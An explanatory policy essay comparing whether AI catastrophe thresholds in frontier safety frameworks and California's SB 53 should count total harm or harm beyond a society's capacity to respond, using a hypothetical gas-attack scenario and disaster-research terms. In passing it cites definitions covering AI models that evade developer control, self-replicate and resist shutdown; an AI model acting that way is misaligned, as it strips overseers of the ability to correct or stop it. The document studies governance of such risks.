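# Should AI catastrophe thresholds measure total harm, or harm beyond society's capacity to respond?

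## Risk, capability thresholds and society's capacity to respond

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on when a model becomes too dangerous to release, or even to keep developing, without extra protection. These frameworks tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or making weapons, because those capabilities could lead to harm on a very large scale. Every framework therefore relies on some judgement about how much harm is too much. A developer or legislator can define a catastrophe as a fixed amount of harm, measured in deaths or money, wherever it occurs. Or they can define it as harm that exceeds what the people affected can deal with, which is roughly how disaster researchers have long defined a disaster.

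Suppose attackers use an AI model to help them make a toxic gas, then release it on the same day in two countries, A and B. In each country, 2,000 people need a hospital ventilator within three days. Country A can ventilate 3,000 patients in that time, and Country B can ventilate 400. If one in ten ventilated patients dies, and half of those who go without a ventilator die, the attack kills 200 people in A and 840 in B. Should a safety framework count the two attacks the same?

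There is a reasonable case for treating the two countries' cases alike. The model gave the same help in both, the gas injured as many people, and A's good hospitals hardly entitle a developer to worry less about people there. But in B, 1,600 people go without treatment, as does anyone else who needs a ventilator that week. A count of the injured doesn't show that B's problem is different in kind from A's.

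### What a frontier safety framework does

Many of the current frameworks go back to an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to publish a framework and set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below them. The commitments are voluntary and do not specify what a threshold should measure. Companies may use model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, "deployment contexts and/or other relevant risk factors", as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold. A threshold that depended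 on a country's hospital capacity would fit that wording. As the summit closed, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* (2024).

The reasoning inside a framework is easiest to follow in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, because Meta works backwards from the harm:

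- **Outcome.** Meta lists catastrophic outcomes it must try to prevent. In one of them, an AI system finds and exploits critical "zero-day" flaws (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in popular software, with large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.
- **Threat scenario.** Its experts then describe how that could come about. Here, a model finds and exploits flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find, for much less money or time than anyone could manage without frontier AI.
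- **Enabling capability.** From the scenario they work out what the model would have to be able to do, in this case to find and exploit vulnerabilities reliably in complex, real-world code.
- **Safeguard.** Evaluators test the model for that capability before any mitigations are in place. If it could "substantially contribute" to the scenario, Meta commits to hold back deployment until safeguards have brought the risk down to a moderate level or lower.

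Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes a similar approach. Google traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets a Critical Capability Level at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The designation requires stronger safeguards, which use extra computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% and reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's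 description of the threshold refers to potential victims only through the words "well-protected" and does not include how fast they could repair their systems.

Meta and Google do take society's ability to respond into account elsewhere. Meta covers only outcomes whose effects are immediate or are inevitable "due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". Google recommends only a middling level of security against theft for models that reach its cyber threshold, partly because automated cyber-defence and "social adaptation" could reduce the damage from a stolen model. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, it instead cites the difficulty of building defences. Both companies make these judgements about defences in general and don't apply them country by country.

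### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A framework can set its threshold at any point along the chain from a model's capabilities to harm, and the choice matters a good deal. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a regulator might say that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries already use such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold describes something a model can do that would make extra safeguards necessary, without specifying a probability or quantity of harm.

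Developers mostly use capability thresholds, mainly because they can measure capabilities. A company can test in-house whether a model writes working exploits. To estimate the risk, it would also have to know how many people want to attack, how able they are, and what Koessler and colleagues call "the level of societal preparedness". There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. Developers therefore use capability as a proxy for risk, though Koessler and colleagues call it an imperfect one. Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is even easier to measure but is a worse proxy. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, gives similar reasons in its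 *Issue Brief* on thresholds. It considers capability thresholds an effective compromise, but concedes that on their own they "may miss important contextual factors" about how people use a system after its release.

Koessler and colleagues would use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds, but for different purposes. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then build a risk model, which maps the pathways from capabilities and other factors to harm, to find the level of capability at which risk would exceed that limit without safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold, which it would use for day-to-day decisions. One advantage is consistency, since the same unit, such as expected deaths, can apply to both cyberattacks and biological weapons. Another is that fixing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to convince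 itself later that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

The objections to risk thresholds are serious, and Koessler and colleagues accept enough of them to say that the thresholds should, for now, inform decisions without determining them. Risk estimates are unreliable, and a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce low ones. Somebody also has to choose the limit, and there is no settled practice to follow. Across industries and jurisdictions, the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion.

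In practice, capability thresholds are still only loosely tied to harm. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider below 25% on defining its risk tolerances, and found that thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that have no measurable meaning. Some frameworks and laws do quantify severe harm. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, argue that even where developers connect capabilities to harm scenarios, the developers mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside conditions, which makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate. Several experts at the Paris AI Action Summit found it hard to translate between risk thresholds and capability thresholds, according to OECD.AI's account of their discussion, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

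It seems to follow that a capability threshold can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. Koessler and colleagues note that it may be too strict if society has strengthened its defences. By the same logic, it may be too lax where those defences are weak.

### Hazard, vulnerability and capacity

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) addresses the "context gap", the habit of testing a model without examining the society it will affect. The paper borrows its terms from disaster research, where they have narrower meanings than in everyday speech. The gas attack can illustrate all of these terms.

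The **hazard** is an event or process that could cause harm, regardless of who is in its way. In the example, it is the cloud of gas. **Exposure** is what the hazard could reach. UNISDR (2015), the UN's disaster-risk office under its former name, uses the word for the location of people, housing, infrastructure and other assets in hazard-prone areas. In the example, everyone downwind is exposed, and so is the hospital if it is downwind too.

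**Vulnerability** is about how badly the exposed people fare. UNDRR's current definition, *Vulnerability* (2017), covers the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or systems more susceptible to a hazard's impacts. The same cloud will put more residents in hospital in a district with draughty, crowded housing and a lot of lung disease than in a healthier district next door.

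The UN's *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology* defines **coping capacity** as the ability to manage adverse conditions with available skills and resources. Gandhi and colleagues confine it to the immediate aftermath of a shock, so it would include ventilators, stocks of antidote and medics trained in chemical injuries. **Adaptive capacity** works over months or years. After an attack, Country B might screen purchases of the ingredients, train more medics and buy ventilators. These measures would reduce the harm from a later attack, but they would not help anyone on the day of the first. **Resilience** is the broadest term. The UN's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* defines it as a society's ability to "resist, absorb, accommodate to and recover from" a hazard's effects in good time, so it covers both the immediate response and the rebuilding.

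The line between vulnerability and coping capacity is blurry. Gandhi and colleagues put a health system's everyday capacity under vulnerability and its emergency services under coping capacity, yet the same ventilator may serve both. They considered a sharper definition of vulnerability, as the harm that results if society makes no meaningful response, but dropped it as too difficult to put into practice. The same difficulty arises when writing the two kinds of limit as formulas.

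### The two rules in symbols

Let H(c, s) be the harm, or the load of casualties, that a model of capability c could cause in society s. Let R(s) be the load that society s can handle, in the same unit and over the same period. Then:

- The **absolute rule** triggers when H(c, s) reaches a fixed amount, H*.
- The **capacity-relative rule** triggers when H(c, s) / R(s) reaches a fixed ratio, k.

k is usually 1, the point at which the load equals the most the society can handle. A cautious rule-maker might choose 0.8, to leave room for patients who would have come to hospital anyway. Setting H* at 1,000 casualties gives the following results for the gas attack and for a smaller attack on B.

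| Event | H | R | H / R | Absolute rule (H* = 1,000) | Capacity-relative rule (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on A | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0.67 | Triggers | Does not trigger |
| Attack on B | 2,000 | 400 | 5 | Triggers | Triggers |
| Smaller attack on B | 500 | 400 | 1.25 | Does not trigger | Triggers |

Each rule is stricter than the other in some cases. The absolute rule covers the larger attack, which A can manage, but not the small one that B cannot.

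The arithmetic works only if H is the load before anyone responds. If H counted deaths after treatment, it would be 200 in A and 840 in B. An absolute limit of 500 deaths would then separate the two countries without using R, because H would already reflect the effect of hospital treatment. Dividing those deaths by hospital capacity would count that effect twice. H should still include exposure and vulnerability. The example gave both countries 2,000 casualties for simplicity, but the same gas would probably injure more people in the more crowded country.

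The period matters as much as the unit. Suppose B's 2,000 patients arrived evenly over 100 days and each needed a ventilator for ten days. B's 400 machines could then treat 4,000 people over the 100 days, and H / R would fall from 5 to 0.5. This slower hazard would no longer trigger the capacity-relative rule, but the result under the absolute rule would not change because the number of casualties is the same.

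Both rules so far deal only with severity. To turn either into a full risk threshold, we would add a likelihood, p, and require that the probability of H reaching H*, or of H / R reaching k, stay below p over a stated period, such as a year. Whoever sets the threshold must also decide whether H includes all the harm or only what the model adds to existing dangers.

Both rules need an estimate of H, which developers find hard to produce. The objection that nobody can forecast the harm from AI therefore applies to capacity-relative limits as well as absolute ones, and capacity-relative limits also need an estimate of R. Including R links the threshold to what happens to people after the event. There are modest precedents for wanting that link. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities must observe stricter risk limits for especially vulnerable groups, in places such as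 schools, hospitals and prisons. Ziosi and colleagues describe Risk Bearing Capacity, an established technique for setting how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability. A capacity-relative threshold would apply the same idea to a society.

An organisation knows whose stability is in question, but with AI somebody has to choose the reference society, s. US nuclear safety goals consider individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues think the territory for AI may have to be unrestricted, since companies offer their models worldwide and a cyberattack can hit a system anywhere. A developer can add up casualties worldwide and compare the total with H*, but it can count A's spare ventilators towards B's capacity only if A can get them to B within three days.

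## Thresholds set by absolute harm

An absolute threshold needs a value for H*, the amount of harm that is too much. Developers and legislators have chosen values ranging from 50 to "thousands" of people harmed, and from $1 billion to hundreds of billions in damage. OpenAI uses the high end in its own safety framework and the low end in a document it published to comply with the law.

### The definitions compared

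OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI still used this framework when it classified Astra, although most of the document dates from 2023.

California's legislature chose much lower figures. Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, makes developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The definition, in the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses exceed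 $1 billion. The model must also do one of three things:

- provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The gas attack would qualify if the model gave the attackers expert-level help that they could not have found in similar form in public sources.

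In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new framework sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The older framework remains in effect, and OpenAI (2026) still calls it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

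Other large developers describe the harm in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote of expected harm "at severe scale" in an update to its framework. The outcome Meta describes for cyberattacks involves large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

| Definition | People | Money | Other conditions |
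|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Single incident; one of three kinds of model behaviour |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Single incident |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No single-incident condition |
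| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No figure | No figure | Existential threats or destabilisation of global systems |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the highest figure for people is at least 40 times the lowest, and the highest figure for money is at least 200 times the lowest. The money figures aren't quite comparable, because California counts damage to property, while OpenAI's older framework counts economic damage, which would presumably include the sales a factory loses while its computers are down.

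Whether a definition includes injuries also matters, because hospital capacity helps determine whether an attack reaches a limit on deaths. In the smaller gas attack, 500 people need a ventilator. Country A can ventilate all of them, and one in ten dies, for a total of 50 deaths. Country B can ventilate only 400, so 40 of those patients die along with half of the other 100, for a total of 90. California's definition would cover the attack in either country, because all 500 victims have serious injuries. The death figure in OpenAI's compliance framework would cover the attack on B and just miss the one on A, although OpenAI's definition could cover A's case on other grounds.

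### Anthropic's change of definition

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of a catastrophe. OpenAI uses the same magnitudes today. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, instead gives the examples of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance documents.

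The threshold seems to have risen. An attack that killed 5,000 people in one city would have met the 2023 example, but it probably wouldn't destabilise any global system. The change has some merit, because a company that worries mainly about the worst outcomes has little use for a number near the bottom of the range. But outsiders can no longer tell with much confidence which events Anthropic has in mind.

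Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns those that could have consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". COVID-19 killed millions of people, but the toll depended on how quickly countries could add hospital beds and make vaccines, as well as on the virus. It is therefore unclear whether an equally dangerous pathogen would meet the threshold in a world that had prepared for it. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic refers only to "serious potential for catastrophic damages", with no comparison.

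The word "destabilization" brings version 3.4 closer to a capacity-relative threshold, because judging whether a shock would destabilise the world's food supply or payment systems requires some idea of how much disruption they can absorb. But Anthropic doesn't specify a reference society or a share of its capacity, so readers can't calculate H / R from the definition.

How a threshold is defined matters less than it once did. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer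 paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. However, it promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

### How capacity enters OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's figure of thousands of casualties does not by itself decide which risks the company tracks. A capability becomes what OpenAI calls a Tracked Category, with thresholds and required safeguards, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

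- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to the severe harm.
- **Measurable.** Evaluators can test for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** A plausible scenario reaches the fixed figure for deaths, injuries or economic damage.
- **Net new.** Nobody could currently bring about the outcome at that scale, with those attackers or at that cost, using existing tools (OpenAI gives those of 2021 as an example) and no frontier AI.
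- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for these criteria, which probably explains why both companies' wording on remediation is almost the same.

The last criterion involves society's capacity to respond. The gas attack meets it in both countries because people fall ill at once. Suppose instead that the attackers use a slow poison that causes no symptoms for a year, and that pharmacies in Country A stock an effective antidote while those in Country B do not. Feasible measures exist in A, but whether they exist in B depends on how fast A or anyone else can send the antidote. OpenAI doesn't specify whose measures count. If a remedy anywhere in the world is enough, the poison falls outside the criterion even though people in B may die because they can't get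 the antidote.

A risk that would kill thousands can therefore go untracked if it fails some other test. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. OpenAI puts some of the remaining risks, including nuclear and radiological ones, in Research Categories. It continues to study these risks and may take precautions, but it does not set capability thresholds for them as it does for biology and cybersecurity.

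OpenAI also refers to society's capacity to respond when it explains individual thresholds. Each category can have a High level, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical level, for models that present a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. For biology, a model reaches Critical if it could help an expert create something comparable to a new Class A agent, the US Centers for Disease Control's term for the most dangerous pathogens. OpenAI says this could kill millions of people, "with few available societal safeguards". For cybersecurity, it worries at the High level that automation could upset the balance between attack and defence. At the Critical level, it considers novel attacks the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce, which presumably makes them hard to prepare for.

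The entry on AI self-improvement comes closest to comparing a load with a capacity. At the Critical level, OpenAI is concerned that AI research could accelerate until the company's "current oversight practices are insufficient" to identify and mitigate new risks. The load is the rate at which new risks appear, and the capacity is the rate at which OpenAI's staff can find and deal with them, so the capacity is in effect one company's rather than society's. But the threshold itself measures only the load, and it would not change if OpenAI doubled the size of its oversight team. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months.

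Both companies also plan to increase society's capacity to respond. OpenAI's framework requires the company to contribute to pandemic preparedness at the Critical level for biology and to better defensive tools at the High level for cybersecurity. Anthropic intends to identify the most worrying routes to novel weapons and send policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. So far, though, the companies mostly use society's capacity to explain why they worry about a given capability, and neither framework has a formula for adjusting a threshold when that capacity changes. OpenAI reviews its Tracked Categories periodically and when it learns significant new information, so it could take better defences into account, but it has no rule for doing so.

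### Testing the case for fixed numbers

A fixed number lets a developer express a pandemic and an attack on a power grid in the same unit, and lets a regulator hold two companies to the same limit. But current definitions use two units, people and money, and different definitions imply different exchange rates between them. California's limits are 50 casualties or $1 billion, which implies $20 million per person. If OpenAI's older figures mean 2,000 casualties or $200 billion, the rate is $100 million per person. These rates are only a rough guide, because neither California nor OpenAI claims to have set a dollar value on a life, and reaching either limit is enough. They do suggest that a cyberattack with large financial losses and few deaths ranks higher relative to a biological attack under California's definition than under OpenAI's.

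Some harms can't be measured well in deaths or property damage. OpenAI includes "harmful manipulation" in its compliance framework, by which it means influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to distort public opinion or undermine democracy. A campaign that changed the result of an election might kill nobody and destroy no property. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing beforehand.

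Supporters can also argue that outsiders can check a fixed number, which is largely true after an event. Officials can establish that an attack killed 51 people more easily than that it overwhelmed a health system. California relies on this when it requires developers to report incidents within 15 days. Developers must report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even if it harms 50 people or fewer.

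Before an event, an auditor can only check a forecast of the harm. None of the definitions in the table states how likely that harm must be. California requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", and OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it. A full risk threshold needs a likelihood as well as a severity, and the published figures give only the severity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, similarly says that nobody can tell "what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI's safeguards against misuse. A capacity-relative threshold would have the same gap, and an auditor would also have to check an estimate of R. The fixed number is therefore easier to audit, but the advantage is limited.

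There is also a moral argument for counting people in absolute terms, because a fixed number gives each life equal weight, whoever and wherever the person is. This is probably the best argument for doing so, but it does not extend to the money limits. A cyberattack that destroys $1 billion of property in a rich city may affect a small fraction of its residents. In a poor region, a similar attack could destroy everything owned by many more people and still cause less than $1 billion in damage. A legislator who wants to give each person equal weight should therefore have doubts about using the same dollar limit everywhere.

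A fixed threshold can also avoid relying on defences that might fail. Country A can ventilate 3,000 patients on an ordinary day, but a power cut or a nurses' strike could reduce that to 1,000 on the day of the attack. A developer that had relaxed its safeguards because of A's hospitals would then have made a serious mistake, which it could have avoided by using a limit of 1,000 casualties. This only works if the limit applies to casualties before treatment. A limit on deaths takes ventilators into account implicitly, as the smaller gas attack shows, and OpenAI's criterion about feasible remedies takes defences into account explicitly. The drawback of ignoring defences is that the threshold also makes no allowance for places that lack them.

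### Unexplained figures and single incidents

The reasons for choosing these particular numbers are hard to find. OpenAI says it set a "high bar" because the most severe risks should receive attention in proportion to their size, and it notes that its safety work also covers many smaller harms. This explains why the figure is high, but it would support a threshold of 500 or 50,000 deaths about as well as one in the thousands.

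The findings at the start of California's Act don't explain its figures either. The casualty threshold was more than 100 people in an earlier California State Assembly committee analysis, but had fallen to more than 50 in another Assembly analysis by September 2025. The $1 billion limit stayed the same, so the implied sum per person doubled from $10 million to $20 million. A legislature can reasonably settle a number through negotiation, as it does with speed limits and tax rates, but nothing in the Act indicates that anyone intended this doubling.

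The Act also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions contain the limits on computing power and revenue, and the department must consider how easily outsiders can verify them. The Act requires no annual review of the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the limits of 50 casualties and $1 billion. The value of a dollar will change, as will hospitals and cyber-defences, but the harm limits will stay the same unless the legislature amends them.

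A further weakness is the restriction to a single incident. Suppose a model with no meaningful human oversight breaks into 30 hospitals over two months, and the resulting delays in treatment kill five people at each. The total is 150 deaths, three times California's figure, but no single break-in kills more than five. A court might treat the campaign as one incident, particularly if it had a single purpose, but the Act doesn't define "incident", so a developer can't be sure. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have included the 30 break-ins much more clearly.

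Without the restriction, a developer might have to add up every small fraud or injury connected with a model over several years, and a widely used product could reach $1 billion in harm without causing anything most people would call a catastrophe. OpenAI's older framework has neither this restriction nor a time limit, so it is unclear how far apart the deaths can be. One of its Research Categories does add harms together, for models that survive and copy themselves, resist shutdown and commit illegal acts that "collectively constitute causing severe harm".

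Under a capacity-relative rule, 30 small break-ins could be worse than a large one or much less serious, depending on when and where they happen. If all 30 hospitals are in the same region and are attacked in the same week, they can't take one another's patients, whereas attacks months apart in different countries may give each health system time to recover. An absolute rule that adds up the deaths treats both patterns alike, and one that applies only to single incidents could miss both.

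### From harm to capability

The figures would matter most if a developer used them to work out which capabilities are dangerous. In principle, a developer that lowered H* from thousands of deaths to 50 should find that some less capable models could now exceed it, and lower its capability threshold too. Readers can check whether this happens by comparing OpenAI's two frameworks.

The compliance framework's top tier for cyber offence has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold that Astra met under the *Preparedness Framework*. The biological thresholds also match. A model that gives a novice meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat is at the High level in the *Preparedness Framework* and in Tier 2 of the compliance framework. The limit on deaths fell by a factor of at least 40, but the main capability thresholds stayed the same.

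This may be defensible, because capabilities may come in steps. A model that can help a novice make a known pathogen might enable an attack that kills 60 people or one that kills 6,000, so the same capability threshold could be right for both limits. The compliance framework also has a lower tier for cyber offence, which covers models that may give material technical help with known methods of attack. But if this defence is correct, the choice of a harm limit between 50 deaths and thousands has little effect on the capability threshold. If it is wrong, at least one of the two frameworks has its thresholds in the wrong place.

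The self-improvement thresholds are even less connected to the figures. OpenAI places a model at the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The company says this may mark the start of an acceleration, and that its safety and security work must have made significant progress by then. That is a sensible reason to prepare, but no calculation links this level of assistance to thousands of deaths.

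California's law does not fill the gap either. It requires large developers to describe how they define and assess the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets them choose the method. A developer can therefore cite the statutory figure of 50 casualties and base its capability thresholds on something else. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave every provider a low score for defining its risk tolerances, which suggests that the problem extends well beyond OpenAI. It would help if developers published the assumptions that link their casualty limit to their capability thresholds: how many attackers there are, how often an attempt succeeds, and how many people a successful attack harms before and after treatment. Outsiders could then change the limit from 50 to 2,000 and see whether the capability thresholds should change.

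## Disaster defined as harm beyond capacity

Under fixed limits, the same gas attack counts the same in Country A and Country B, although it leaves A with spare ventilators and B with 1,600 patients it cannot ventilate. Disaster researchers and relief agencies have long used definitions that distinguish such cases. Some of these definitions are now working rules with formulas and sums of money attached, so there is a record of how well they work.

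### How the UN changed its definition

The UN's disaster-risk office issued its first list of terms in 2002 and revised it in 2004 and 2009, according to UNISDR's *Proposed Updated Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2015). UNISDR's *Terminology*, one of the early lists, defines a disaster as a serious disruption that causes losses too great for the people affected to handle with their own resources. The 2009 revision kept this test almost word for word. Large losses alone therefore did not make an event a disaster. In effect, the UN had chosen a capacity-relative threshold with k equal to 1, although it did not quantify losses or capacity.

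The General Assembly adopted the current, looser definition on 2 February 2017, according to the *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*. Under this definition, a disaster is a serious disruption "at any scale" that results when hazardous events interact with exposure, vulnerability and capacity, and leads to human, material, economic or environmental losses. The test of whether a society can cope using its own resources now appears only in an explanatory note, where the United Nations says the effects "may test or exceed the capacity of a community or society to cope", and so may require help from neighbouring areas, the national government or abroad.

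Country A's hospitals can ventilate all 2,000 victims, so under the 2009 wording the attack might be a terrible crime and a medical emergency but not a disaster. Under the 2017 wording, it is a disaster if it seriously disrupts the life of the community, which a gas attack almost certainly would. Capacity now helps explain how bad a disaster is but no longer determines whether an event counts as one.

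The older test still affects how the UN describes a disaster's size. A small-scale disaster affects only local communities but requires help from beyond them, and a large-scale disaster requires national or international help. A serious disruption that a town handles by itself fits neither definition.

Other institutions disagree about whether to include capacity. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, has collected several European definitions. The Council of Europe defines a disaster as causing damage that local resources cannot relieve without outside help. The EU's Civil Protection Mechanism, which coordinates aid between countries, requires only an actual or possible severe impact on people, the environment or property. Under the U.S. Code, a "catastrophic incident" may be one that rapidly exceeds the resources of state and local government and the private sector, but it does not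 have to be. A capacity-relative threshold for AI would therefore have plenty of precedents, but disaster specialists do not all define disasters that way.

### A definition based on capacity, a database based on casualties

The Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED), at the University of Louvain in Belgium, set up a world database of disasters called EM-DAT in 1988. Under EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts*, a disaster is an event that "overwhelms local capacity" and makes it necessary to ask for national or international help. To decide what goes into the database, however, CRED uses the simpler tests in EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*. An event needs to meet only one of them:

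- at least ten people are dead or missing
- at least 100 people are affected, injured or homeless
- the authorities declare an emergency or call for international assistance.

In a paper about the database, Delforge gives the capacity definition and the numerical criteria in the same sentence, but they can classify the same event differently. A coach crash that killed ten people in a large city would enter the database even if the city could easily cope. A fire that injured 60 people on an island with one doctor would be left out unless the authorities declared an emergency or appealed for help. The casualty thresholds are absolute. Appeals for help reflect capacity, but only as far as governments are willing to admit that they can't cope.

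EM-DAT also excludes conflict, violence and terrorism, so the gas attack would not appear in it for either country. This limits its value as a model for frontier safety frameworks, which are largely about deliberate misuse. It is still a useful warning that a regulator could adopt a definition based on capacity, find that nobody can measure capacity quickly enough, and end up counting casualties instead.

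### Emergencies, disasters and catastrophes

The sociologist Quarantelli (2000) argued in *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* that these events differ in kind as well as in degree. He based the distinction on field studies of how organisations behave under pressure. A ratio such as H / R represents only differences in degree.

Emergency services follow their usual routines in an everyday emergency, but in a disaster they have to work with strangers, give up some of their independence, and accept a lower standard of care so that treatment reaches more people. After one large fire in Canada, 346 organisations responded, including 31 fire departments and 27 federal bodies.

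A catastrophe also damages a community's ability to respond. It wrecks most of the buildings, often including police stations, fire stations and clinics. Local officials can't do their jobs, most everyday activities stop at the same time, and neighbouring towns can't help because they have been hit too. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90% of the homes on St Croix in the US Virgin Islands, so people could not move in with relatives nearby. By contrast, the 1985 Mexico City earthquake destroyed less than 2% of the city's housing, and life in many areas went on almost normally. Quarantelli judges a loss relative to the total, so losing 50 homes may not even be a disaster for a metropolitan area but would be a catastrophe for a small village.

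This is good support for a relative measure, but it also exposes a fault in the simple formula H / R, which treats load and capacity as independent. A catastrophe increases the load and also reduces the capacity. If the gas reached A's hospitals and put half of their 3,000 ventilators out of use, R would fall to 1,500 and H / R would rise from 0.67 to 1.33. The attack would then trigger the capacity-relative rule even though no more people were injured. R should therefore be the capacity that remains after the event, which may be much lower than the capacity before it if the event is a cyberattack on the hospitals.

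The same problem applies to help from outside. In the SSRC's *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay on Hurricane Katrina, Quarantelli pointed out that the small cities of southern Mississippi could normally have expected help from New Orleans. None came, because 80% of New Orleans was under water. An estimate of R that relied on help from neighbouring cities would have been wrong during the hurricane.

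### The capacity test in AI policy

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, brought the UN's language on disasters into AI policy in May 2024. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) drafted definitions for a common system of reporting AI incidents. Its worst category of actual harm is the "AI disaster", a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources". To count as serious, an incident must cause a death or another grave harm, such as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The paper also drew on the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation's idea of a disaster.

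The OECD's draft makes the borrowed phrase part of its test for a disaster, whereas the UN's note uses it to describe what may happen in one. Under the draft, an incident only has to "test" capacity, so the attack on A would probably qualify because it would fill two-thirds of the available ventilators. The definition would then put A and B in the same category, which defeats much of the purpose of a capacity test. A stricter version would require the incident to exceed capacity.

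Perset and Aranda also define a serious AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. This definition is closer to what a frontier safety framework needs, because a developer has to act before the harm occurs. But the OECD's purpose was to help countries record and compare incidents. The draft has no numbers and triggers no safeguards, and each jurisdiction may judge seriousness for itself.

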